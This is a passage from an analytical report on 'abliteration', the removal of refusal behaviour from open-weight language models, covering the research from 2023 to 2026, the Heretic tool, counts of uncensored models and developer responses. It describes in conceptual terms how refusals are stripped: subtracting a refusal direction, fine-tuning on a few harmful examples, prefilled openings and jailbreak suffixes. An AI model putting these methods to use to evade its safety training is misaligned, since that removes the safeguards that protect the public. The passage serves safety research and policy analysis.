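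Panickssery's earlier steering work has a similar background. She wrote her August 2023 post as a participant in the Scholars programme, where her mentor was Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who also co-wrote the later steering paper. At least one person at Anthropic therefore very likely knew in 2023 that Llama 2 had a refusal vector and that subtracting it made the model answer some questions it would otherwise refuse. That is much less than knowing that an edit to the weights could remove most refusals from a whole range of models.

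Anthropic's researchers were also working on similar ideas. The preview cites their earlier writing on "high-level action features", internal signals that set off a whole course of behaviour, as a possible description of the refusal direction. It also cites a later Anthropic update, which suggested that a single direction governed "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when a hidden trigger is present. Neither piece establishes that the researchers had tried the same thing on refusals, though they could easily have done so.

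No public document shows that a laboratory had removed refusals in this way before 27 April 2024. The argument over credit gave well-informed people a natural occasion to mention such work, but the earlier work they named was all public. Panickssery said that, as far as she could tell, her 2023 post was the earliest work on changing refusals by altering a chat model's activations in this way. But if she knew of unpublished experiments at Anthropic, she might not have been free to mention them.

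## Why refusals are easy to remove, and how far the explanation holds

By the middle of 2024, people had removed refusals from chat models either by training on a few examples or by making a single edit to the weights. It was less clear why safety training was so easy to reverse. Researchers offered two kinds of explanation that year, one about which words of a reply safety training changes and one about what it does to the weights. Both fit the models the researchers tested, but studies from 2025 and 2026 found more structure behind a refusal than either explanation accounts for.

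### The first few tokens

For their June 2024 paper on shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues generated a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests, using a GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training they had already undone. They then ran these answers through a chat model and its base model and measured how much the two models' next-token predictions differed at every token.

Their measure, KL divergence, compares two sets of probabilities:

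*D = Σ p(token) × ln [p(token) / q(token)]*

Here *p* is the chat model's probability for a token, *q* is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. In an invented example, the only possible openings are a refusal and a compliant one. If the chat model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and the base model does so 10% of the time, then *D* = 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln (1/9), or about 1.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If both models give the same probabilities, every logarithm is zero and so is *D*.

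For both Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the divergence between the chat and base models' predictions was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones. Once the opening was in place, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did. A chat model would hardly ever write such an opening on its own, so the comparison describes how it behaves after something has made it depart from its usual response.

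The likely reason is that changing the opening is enough to satisfy the training. The chance of a harmful answer is a product:

*P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training cuts the chance of a harmful opening from 70% to 1% but leaves the chance that the model continues a harmful answer, once it has started, at 95%. The overall chance of a harmful answer falls from 66.5% to just under 1%. Ordinary safety training doesn't reduce the second number, because people who write sample replies don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies it generates itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

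The base model also needs little training to continue a refusal, because the ordinary text it was trained on contains many refusals. Gemma's base model gave harmful replies to 85% of the requests, but to between 1% and 14% of them when its reply began with a refusal phrase.

This account explains several weaknesses that had seemed unrelated. Jailbreak suffixes typically work by making an agreeable opening more likely, and if someone samples enough replies, one will probably not start with a refusal, just by chance. The account also fits what happens in fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the largest corrections were at the first few tokens, where the harmful answers were least probable. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, and to 87.9% after six.

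Others had noticed parts of this earlier. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published jailbreak suffixes they had found by searching for ones that made a model begin by agreeing. In January 2024, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues described a similar pattern across tokens and used it in a jailbreak. Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models, posted what it called a trivial jailbreak of Llama 3 soon after the model's release that April. Qi and colleagues cite it as an example of the same weakness. Anyone running a model on their own computer can set how its reply begins, so users may have encountered the effect earlier without recording it.

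By 2024 Anthropic also let customers write the start of Claude's reply, which its documentation described as a way to get "better steerability". The company evidently knew that the start of a reply influences the rest, but this doesn't show what it knew about refusals.

### Training a model to recover

If safety training fails because it affects only the opening of an answer, training that reaches further into the answer should help. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a harmful answer begins, then abruptly turns into a refusal. They built the examples from 256 harmful requests and varied the point where the refusal began. They had to start from the finished chat model because Meta's safety training process is not public. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers.

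| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with part of a harmful answer (shortest start tested) | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with part of a harmful answer (longest start tested) | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreak suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model stayed about as useful as before. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened its refusals less than it weakened the original model's, but anyone with the weights could still undo the training by fine-tuning on harmful examples, though less completely in several cases. Safety training can therefore affect a response well beyond its first tokens and still be easy to reverse.

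A second experiment tested the importance of the opening more directly. While fine-tuning the models, the researchers penalised changes to predictions for the first five tokens and left later ones almost free to change. After training on 100 harmful examples with this penalty, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, against 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing the opening. The penalty could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights chooses their own training method and has no reason to include it.

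How far into a reply safety training has an effect also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with a version that organises the training in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. So the pattern that Qi and colleagues found is a common result of safety training, but developers can avoid at least some of it.

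### What changes in the weights

In February 2024, Wei and colleagues traced Llama 2's refusals to about 3% of its weights. Isolating those weights took work because refusing uses much of the same computation as answering. A model has to process the meaning of a request for help with fraud before it can decline it. The team scored every weight twice, once for how much refusals depended on it and once for how much ordinary answers did. When they deleted the top-scoring weights by refusal score alone, average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 58% to about 35%, roughly what guessing would achieve. To remove the refusals and keep a working model, they had to spare the weights that ordinary answers also depended on.

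Even then, they claim only that accuracy stayed above 50% when up to 3% of the weights were deleted, so some of the edited models may have lost a fair amount of ability. A finer-grained method gave a cleaner result. A large table of weights is equivalent to a sum of much simpler tables, and the number needed is its rank. For the Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, the rank was 4,096. Wei and colleagues could break the refusals by removing fewer than 100 of these simpler tables, about 2.5%. After one such edit, accuracy was 58% and the model failed to refuse 71% of plainly worded harmful requests.

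Freezing far more than 3% of the weights still did not stop fine-tuning from removing refusals. When the researchers froze the 67% of weights most important to refusals, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples left 89% of harmful requests unrefused, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Both figures are far above what Qi and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning in 2023, probably in part because Wei and colleagues identified refusals by their stock phrases. Freezing weights failed where the penalty on opening tokens succeeded, presumably because many different changes to the weights can produce the same change in the opening.

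Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a different behaviour, toxic language, in the second-smallest version of GPT-2. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's activations, then searched for weights whose output pointed in the direction the classifier had learned. Many of these weights made insults and obscenities more likely. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation to prefer clean text, which cut its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

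The training had made tiny changes throughout the network but left the toxic weights almost exactly as they were. Together, the changes shifted the activations so that they triggered those weights less often. Lee and colleagues describe the toxic behaviour as bypassed, not removed. To check this, they made seven of the triggers more sensitive. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above where it began, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

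Wei and colleagues located refusals in a small part of the network, whereas Lee and colleagues found a change spread across all of it. Even setting aside the different models and behaviours, these findings are compatible, because Wei and colleagues looked for the weights the behaviour depends on and Lee and colleagues looked for the weights training had altered. GPT-2's training was shallow in two of the three senses, since the old behaviour survived and a small edit brought it back, but the change was not confined to a small part of the model.

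Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, looked for the change that safety training itself makes. They trained small networks on an artificial language in which each input combined an operation with some text to apply it to. Some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb", and safety training taught the network to answer those with a blank. The researchers then subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

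*ΔW = W (after safety training) − W (before)*

This difference, ΔW, was small and had almost no effect on safe inputs. On unsafe inputs, it added a component that the old weights could hardly produce, so the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. The unsafe cluster varied mostly along one direction, which fits the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in full-sized models. When the researchers increased ΔW, the weakest of their three training methods became more resistant to jailbreaks without getting worse at safe tasks.

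They found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but for those models they compared the base versions with the finished chat versions. The differences therefore include everything Meta did to turn the base models into assistants, so the results support the general picture but don't isolate the effect of safety training.

A small change may be enough because the base model already contains part of the mechanism. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, and that refusal directions taken from chat models also work in base models.

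### One direction or several

A model may have more than one refusal direction, even though removing a single direction stops most refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that can control refusal in 2025, and that these form "concept cones". A concept cone is the set of directions you get by mixing a few basic ones in any positive proportions. If refusal has this shape, a search for the best refusal direction will return only one of many.

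Joad and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same direction for different kinds of refusal. They collected 11 sets of requests. Some sets concerned hate speech or crime. Others contained requests that were too vague to answer, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated the model as a person. One set contained harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. The researchers calculated a direction for each set using Arditi and colleagues' method.

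They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. In Google's Gemma 2, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals of vague or impossible requests.

Yet adding almost any of these directions strongly enough made the three tested models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The test set had 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and each model had refused half of the set before steering. The directions differed in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction from requests that treated the model as human produced refusals stressing that the model was not human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

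In Alibaba's Qwen, however, the direction from incomplete requests left refusal rates almost unchanged, at 50% for harmful requests and 47% for harmless ones. Most results were also close to 100%, so two directions could differ in strength without producing visibly different results. Joad and colleagues saw the same general trade-off with weaker steering, so the similarity is probably real, but "nearly identical" slightly overstates it.

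To explain it, they used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. A small core of features appeared in all the kinds of refusal, and a longer list appeared in only one or a few. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of largely shared features. Steering along any of them strengthens the common core, which makes the model refuse, while the specialised features affect the wording.

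A shared core would also explain how removing one direction can work when there are several. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing the first from the second leaves about 87% of the second's length, while removing their average from both leaves only 50% of each. Arditi and colleagues averaged over many kinds of harmful request, so their direction may have captured much of what the refusals had in common.

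The removal experiments by Joad and colleagues partly support this. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 sets stopped between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. The paper also says that refusals on safety grounds collapsed when the researchers removed only the single main safety direction, but its figures show that this stopped just 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals across the mixed test. That test included other kinds of refusal, which might account for some of the gap. The low figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier work, which used a single direction to get harmful answers to most requests from the same seven-billion-weight Qwen model. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the paper's steering results are stronger evidence than its removal results. All three of its models have between seven and nine billion weights, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about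 much larger ones.

The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A single direction can effectively control refusals without fully explaining how the model produces them, just as one main switch can cut the power to a house with many circuits.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open what the refusal direction represents. It could encode the harmfulness of the request, the refusal itself, or some of each. According to the summary in *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025, finding a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. They also showed that under a jailbreak, a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

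The 2023 test of jailbreak suffixes on Vicuna had hinted at this. *Minionese* reports the same separation in some languages with less training data, where models often complied with requests that their activations marked as harmful. If the separation holds generally, abliteration probably leaves a model able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and mainly cuts the link between recognising harm and refusing.

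Jain and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. In their experiments, successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, as if the network had not detected that the input was unsafe. This may be because they used an artificial language in which "unsafe" meant only that the network should give the blank answer, so the network did not need to represent harm separately from refusal. A model trained on ordinary text learns a great deal about harm before anyone trains it to refuse.

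The separation also changes how to interpret the first-tokens account. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply gets longer. The distinction appears mainly when the researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the activations for the reply's own words. So a chat model may still have the information it needs to stop when it continues a harmful answer as its base model would, but safety training has not taught it to use that information so late in a reply.

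### From refusals to alignment in general

Refusal is only one trained behaviour, and none of these studies tested a model's honesty, character or goals in the same way. The findings therefore don't show that these would be as easy to remove as refusals, or that all alignment is shallow.

The best argument for the broader claim is that the explanations hardly depend on anything specific to refusals. Developers train other behaviour with largely the same methods, which reward the replies a model gives during training but do little to shape what it would do in situations that training never reaches. These methods also commonly penalise moving far from the original model, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is why their training left the toxic weights in place and worked around them. If so, other trained behaviour should also consist of small adjustments to what pre-training produced.

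Some evidence about behaviors other than refusal supports this. The GPT-2 experiment concerned toxicity. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, whom Qi and colleagues cite, compared base models with assistants on more general requests and found that the differences faded as replies went on. The LIMA paper had proposed something close to this about assistant training as a whole. Rimsky and colleagues, in their steering work on Llama 2, found directions for sycophancy and for corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), so someone with the weights can turn dispositions other than refusal up or down.

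However, refusal is unusually easy to isolate. It is close to a yes-or-no decision, it comes at the start of the reply, and its wording barely changes from one request to the next. Honesty has none of these features. A model can mislead in any sentence, on any subject, so training on whole answers cannot make it honest by changing only the first five tokens. A character trait such as patience is like honesty in this respect. The shortcut that Qi and colleagues identified may result from the form refusals take and tell us little about other training.

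Some evidence also suggests that refusal and honesty are separate inside the model. Removing the refusal direction lowered models' truthfulness scores only slightly, and the drop should have been much larger if honesty depended on the same mechanism. This evidence is modest because truthfulness tests also measure what a model learned in pre-training. Even if honesty is separate from refusal, it could be just as easy to remove.

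For people worried about open weights, "shallow" matters mainly in the sense of "easy to undo", and in that sense the broader claim is plausible. OpenAI needed only 80 examples to shift GPT-3's answers on sensitive subjects. The fact that the capability survives training is a much weaker objection to honesty training than to refusal training. An honest model should still be able to write a convincing lie for a novelist, but refusals were meant to keep dangerous knowledge from people, and the model still has that knowledge when the refusals are gone.

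A direct test would train against different behaviours in the same way and compare how easily each one changed. In the 2023 studies, a few harmful examples removed refusals and hardly affected school mathematics, but the examples targeted refusals, so the results don't establish that refusals are more fragile. The researchers did not train a model on ten wrong sums and check its arithmetic, or on ten lies and check its honesty on other subjects. Goals would be harder to test, because the experiments described here measured what models wrote and how their activations changed, and a model's answers could change a great deal without revealing whether it ever had stable goals.

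## Automated tools and mass redistribution, 2025 to 2026

In the summer of 2024, abliterating a chat model still took some programming, even with FailSpy's library and Labonne's tutorial. Two years later, a free program could do it in minutes, and people who did not want to run the program could download an abliterated model or pay a company to run one. Hobbyists built most of these tools. Academics and security firms then tried to find out how many abliterated models existed, how well abliteration worked and what else it changed.

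### Heretic

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released the program Heretic on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025. Users of earlier tools had to choose where to edit the network and how strongly, and their results depended on those choices. Heretic makes those choices automatically, as Young (2026) explains in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a comparison of removal methods. NPR reported in May 2026 that the process can take as little as a few minutes (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News).

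Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security firm Alice, told NPR that removing a model's safety training used to be work for a senior employee of a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. He overstates the change, because hobbyists had been abliterating models since 2024 and a $400 laptop can handle only small ones. But with Heretic, users no longer had to understand the method to abliterate a model.

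Weidmann told NPR that an AI model is a tool for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever. He is working to keep Heretic available in case sites such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down.

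Hartford had made a similar case in 2023, but Weidmann's argument about power is new. It is hard to reconcile with his comparison of a model to a search engine, because people lose little by not having an unrestricted model if all it does is retrieve information. And if a model gives its owner enough power to entrench a ruling class, its misuse matters more than the misuse of a search engine.

In late April 2026, NCITE hosted a demonstration of abliterated models for members of the House of Representatives. NCITE is a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, supported by the Department of Homeland Security. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market", though it is publicly available on Hugging Face and GitHub.

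NPR's evidence of harm was anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user recommended Heretic to another who wanted to make scam calls. Nobody can easily find out how typical these cases are, because the models run on users' own computers.

### Three counts of uncensored models

NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Two studies produced quite different totals.

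| Source | Period covered | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to 9 September 2025 | Repositories that match a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face, with no method given | Over 6,000 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Repositories that an AI classifier linked to removing safeguards | 12,360 |

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "jailbreak". Some of his terms, including "roleplay" and "unlock", could just as well describe a model that refuses as often as any other. In January 2026 the journal published a two-page notice about the article (Sokhansanj, 2026). The figures given here come from the original article, published in October 2025.

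For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs also began with a keyword search, in Chinese and Japanese as well as English, but then had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected 30% of them as false matches. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges of several models and 178 malicious datasets. A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a home computer.

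The totals therefore differ mainly because they measure different things. Sokhansanj included models from 2023 but stopped two months before people began uploading models made with Heretic. NPR's figure leaves out models that people uncensored by fine-tuning, and probably includes copies. The 3,471 originals come closest to the number of times someone removed a model's refusals. That figure is still uncertain because 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement and looked for models only on Hugging Face.

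The trend is more reliable than the totals, although part of NPR's tenfold rise may reflect the growing popularity of the word "abliterated". 10a Labs counted about 89 original uncensored models published per month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after it. Heretic accounted for a little over half of the later output. The other roughly 150 models a month, which were made in other ways or had no label, still well exceeded the earlier average, so Heretic was a large part of the increase but probably not all of it.

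### Copies, downloads and applications

At least 1,055 accounts published original uncensored models, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging was far more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three, mradermacher, took requests from the public and had published 2,905 of these copies.

According to 10a Labs, the models are hard to withdraw because deleting an original leaves its copies in place under other accounts and on other sites. The argument is sound, but the main example supports it only weakly. The account Triangle104, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the study's data collection ended. 10a Labs writes that the account's models persist elsewhere but does not say how many.

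The number of uploads is also a poor guide to how much models are used. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across his whole collection, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from five accounts made up about 61% of the collection's downloads. Downloads can exceed the number of users, since someone who runs a model on a fresh rented machine may have to download it again.

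10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. The company classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic appeared and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a service that makes models easy to install. A few convenient models apparently mattered more to people building applications than thousands of new ones.

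The most widely used family, Dolphin, appeared in 30% of the applications. Eric Hartford created it, and his earlier filtered WizardLM was among the first uncensored models. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, later commissioned a version of Dolphin from him, so at least one early hobbyist had become a commercial supplier.

In *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, Wright (2026) argues that fears about open weights have at least as much to do with winning the AI race at home as with safety. In 10a Labs' study, 38% of the repositories were built from Chinese models and 57% from Western ones, though the two had been nearly level since mid-2025. 10a Labs attributes the rise of Chinese models to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen family, not to a preference for Chinese models.

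### Abliterated models for rent

Someone with a home computer can run a small uncensored model but not one of the largest. A company can run a large one on its own machines and charge for access. This was rare in the autumn of 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

On 31 August 2026 the start-up Abliteration began offering an edited version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released that month. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes the edited version as Abliteration's latest model, so the service already existed. However, SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, presents the service as new. Customers can use the model through a web browser or connect their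 own software to it.

The company's co-founder, whom the summary identifies only as Devon, argues that people who defend computer systems need to imitate attackers and should be able to "move as fast as possible". Some security firms agree that such models are useful for testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm.

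The defenders' case would be stronger if Abliteration knew who its customers were. Unlike a hobbyist who uploads weights, the operator of a hosted model can check identities, monitor for abuse and block users. According to SC Media, Abliteration was working on ways to prevent violence and let customers add their own filters, but had no robust identity checks. The company also promises on its product page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, to keep no record of what customers ask or what the model answers. This protects legitimate customers' privacy but makes abuse harder to investigate.

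Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* that the company introduced the cheaper version in October, the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Site owners were still rushing to fix the flaws.

### Where hobbyists led

The case that hobbyists were ahead of everyone else is strongest in this period. In 2024 they had followed the researchers. Abliteration's documentation, *What is abliteration*, credits FailSpy with publishing the technique, but the researchers had posted theirs ten days before his first abliterated model. By 2026 hobbyists were often first. Young found that several refinements meant to make the edit less damaging to the model were documented mainly in blog posts, and that there was little academic evidence on them.

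The clearest example is arbitrary-rank ablation, or ARA, which became Heretic's default method. ARA adjusts selected tables of weights until their output for harmful requests resembles their output for harmless ones, and is designed to leave the output for harmless requests unchanged. Unlike the original edit, it does not require finding a direction. Its developer presented it in a proposed change to Heretic's code, without a research paper, and nobody had published an independent evaluation.

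University researchers were still contributing, and devised some of the methods that remove several directions. In autumn 2026, Anthropic used abliteration to test a competitor's model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the edit cut the refusal rate of GLM-5.3 to 6%, and that of a lighter version to 14%. Before the edit, GLM-5.3 had refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are unsafe, but the result is close to what one would expect from earlier work.

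Hobbyists were less far ahead in measurement. ARA's developer claimed that the original edit usually worked well on older models but was "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones, where ARA did better. If this was right, safety training had become harder to remove with the original edit, and hobbyists had already found a way around the improvement. Nobody had tested the claim independently until November 2026.

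### Are newer models harder to edit?

Young, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, compared five pairs of older and newer models. Two pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen family and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. He edited every model with ARA and with three or four methods that remove directions, giving each method the same search budget and the same limit on how far it could change the model's first-token predictions. He then tested the edited models on 972 harmful requests that had not been used in the search, and used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to identify refusals.

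His measure is a simple difference:

*change = refusals left in the newer model − refusals left in the older model*

A positive change means the newer model kept more of its refusals after an edit. If the edit left the older model refusing 10% of requests and the newer one refusing 30% (invented figures), the change would be +20 percentage points.

The change ranged from −1 to +37 points for the direction-removal methods and from −26 to +34 for ARA. The first range gives the developer's claim some support, since newer models were about as easy to edit with those methods as their predecessors, or harder. But only one increase, for the direction-removal methods on OLMo, was clearly larger than the variation Young would expect from running the same edit again.

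On newer models, ARA lost less of its effectiveness than the other methods did for Gemma and OLMo, as its developer would have predicted, but it appeared to lose more for one of the Qwen pairs. The results also depended on the test requests. The newer Gemma's apparent resistance to the older methods came entirely from a set of requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself. On the public test sets, it was easier to edit than the older Gemma.

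Young did not look inside the models to find out why they differed. Newer safety training may spread refusal more widely through the network, and developers had begun to train some models to resist having refusal removed. A change in network design can also make an edit less effective, and later layers sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones. A newer model may also refuse more before it is edited. These factors vary between developers, so there was little reason to expect a model's release date to predict the outcome.

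The study's limits apply to both its reassuring and its worrying results. Young ran ARA only once on each model, and some of his conclusions changed when he allowed the edit to alter the model more. WildGuard agrees only moderately with human judgement on ordinary models, and nobody had checked it on edited ones. The fixed search budget is the most important limit for security, because a model that keeps 37 points more of its refusals after one limited search might lose them in a longer one.

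### How hobbyists measure success

Heretic scores its edits with two quick measurements. It counts refusal phrases in short replies, and it measures how much the edit changed the model's first-token predictions, using the KL divergence that researchers had used to study shallow safety alignment. People who publish abliterated models often report the same two numbers, so they are evaluating the edit on the measures Heretic was built to optimize.

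Both signals can mislead. An unreviewed report on Heretic's GitHub page describes a test in which the phrase count found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests and an AI judge found more than 33. Young expected the same bias in his own comparison but did not find it. His phrase counts agreed with WildGuard on average, though the two differed by a mean of 7 points on individual models. Phrase counts may therefore be good enough to describe a large group of models but not to rank two similar ones.

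A small change in the first token's probabilities did not guarantee that a model had kept its abilities, because a reply can begin normally and go wrong later.

Independent tests also show smaller effects than some of the makers' own tests. Venice.ai reported that its Dolphin model refused 2.2% of requests. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models from many makers, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified ones. An earlier version of the study, cited by 10a Labs, put the average for modified models at 74.1%. The Venice.ai and Sokhansanj tests used different models and requests, so their results don't contradict each other, but models described as "uncensored" evidently vary widely in how often they comply.

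His result also depends on which AI model judges the replies. When he compared several models' judgments with his own on 300 replies, GPT-5 agreed with him about compliance 99.7% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 only 68.3%. Hobbyists who use whatever judge is free and convenient could easily get a very different score for the same model.

Official figures are not an obvious alternative. Developers measure safety privately, by their own standards, and need not publish the results, according to criticism in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published in July 2026 in CTC Sentinel by West Point's counterterrorism centre.

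### What else the edit changes

Abliteration is marketed as removing refusal while leaving everything else unchanged, including general ability and instruction following. There was some evidence against this from the start, since Arditi and colleagues found slightly lower truthfulness scores in 2024. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes in a task unrelated to refusal.

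Aleksander Fafuła, an independent researcher, had models predict whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming week. He compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with abliterated versions of each, both made by the same prolific hobbyist account. Each of the four models made 5,400 predictions covering 18 weeks, using the same briefings. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between a model and its edited version had to be a side effect of the editing.

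The abliterated models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited Qwen's stated confidence rose by 0.109, while the edited Gemma's fell by a tiny but consistent 0.008. If the edit had merely made the models less inhibited, both should presumably have become more confident.

None of the four could predict share prices, so the extra optimism came from a change of inclination, not a loss of skill. Fafuła worries that people use these models as agents, which make decisions on someone's behalf. A business that picks an abliterated model to avoid needless refusals may also get one that is more willing to bet on good news.

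Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting his data, and only the one about optimism was confirmed. He expected the original models to give very low confidence scores more often, but hardly any model gave such scores. He also expected the edited models to express less doubt, and they did use fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty". But he had not fixed his list of words in advance, and when he added words of concession such as "although", the result for Gemma reversed. He discloses all of this, which makes the optimism result more credible, but that result comes from one task, two models and one maker's edits. He also had no model edited along an unrelated direction for comparison, so it is unclear whether removing refusal caused the optimism or whether any similar edit would have.

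He also had to throw away a complete set of results because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting conversations, which garbled the instructions it received. Ordinary users who download a repackaged model are unlikely to notice such a fault, and may blame the edit for any problems it causes.

### Compliance and competence

A model that agrees to a request may still be unable to carry it out. Young cites a study in which removing a single direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. He also cites research in which edited coding models agreed to plant vulnerabilities in software, but their success depended on their size.

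Sokhansanj's evidence does not establish his conclusion that users can remove safeguards without losing capability. He based it on the finding that only about 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense. A reply can look sensible and still be useless, so testing the same model before and after the edit on tasks with checkable answers would give stronger evidence.

Most of the models in these counts are small, which limits their usefulness to anyone, including criminals. In 10a Labs' data, 41% had between three and eight billion weights, a size that suits a laptop. GLM-5.3 is larger and more capable. In Anthropic's tests, it produced complete working attacks on Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as the 56 by Anthropic's own Mythos. Running it at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. Few hobbyists have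 that much at home, but Abliteration's customers do not need their own hardware.

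## How developers changed their defences and releases, 2024 to 2026

A developer that expects users to strip out its model's refusals can train the model to make the refusals harder to remove, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. It can also test what the model can do without refusals before deciding whether to publish it, or keep the weights private. These choices, and the sources a developer cites for them, are evidence of what it knew and when, and OpenAI has left the fullest record of them.

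### OpenAI's view in March 2024

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for comments on models with widely available weights. OpenAI (2024) replied on 27 March that developers of open models may be unable to rely on safeguards around the model, because a malicious user with the weights can often remove them. It added that pre-release testing should cover what such a user could do to the model, "including by finetuning", and that it already ran some such tests.

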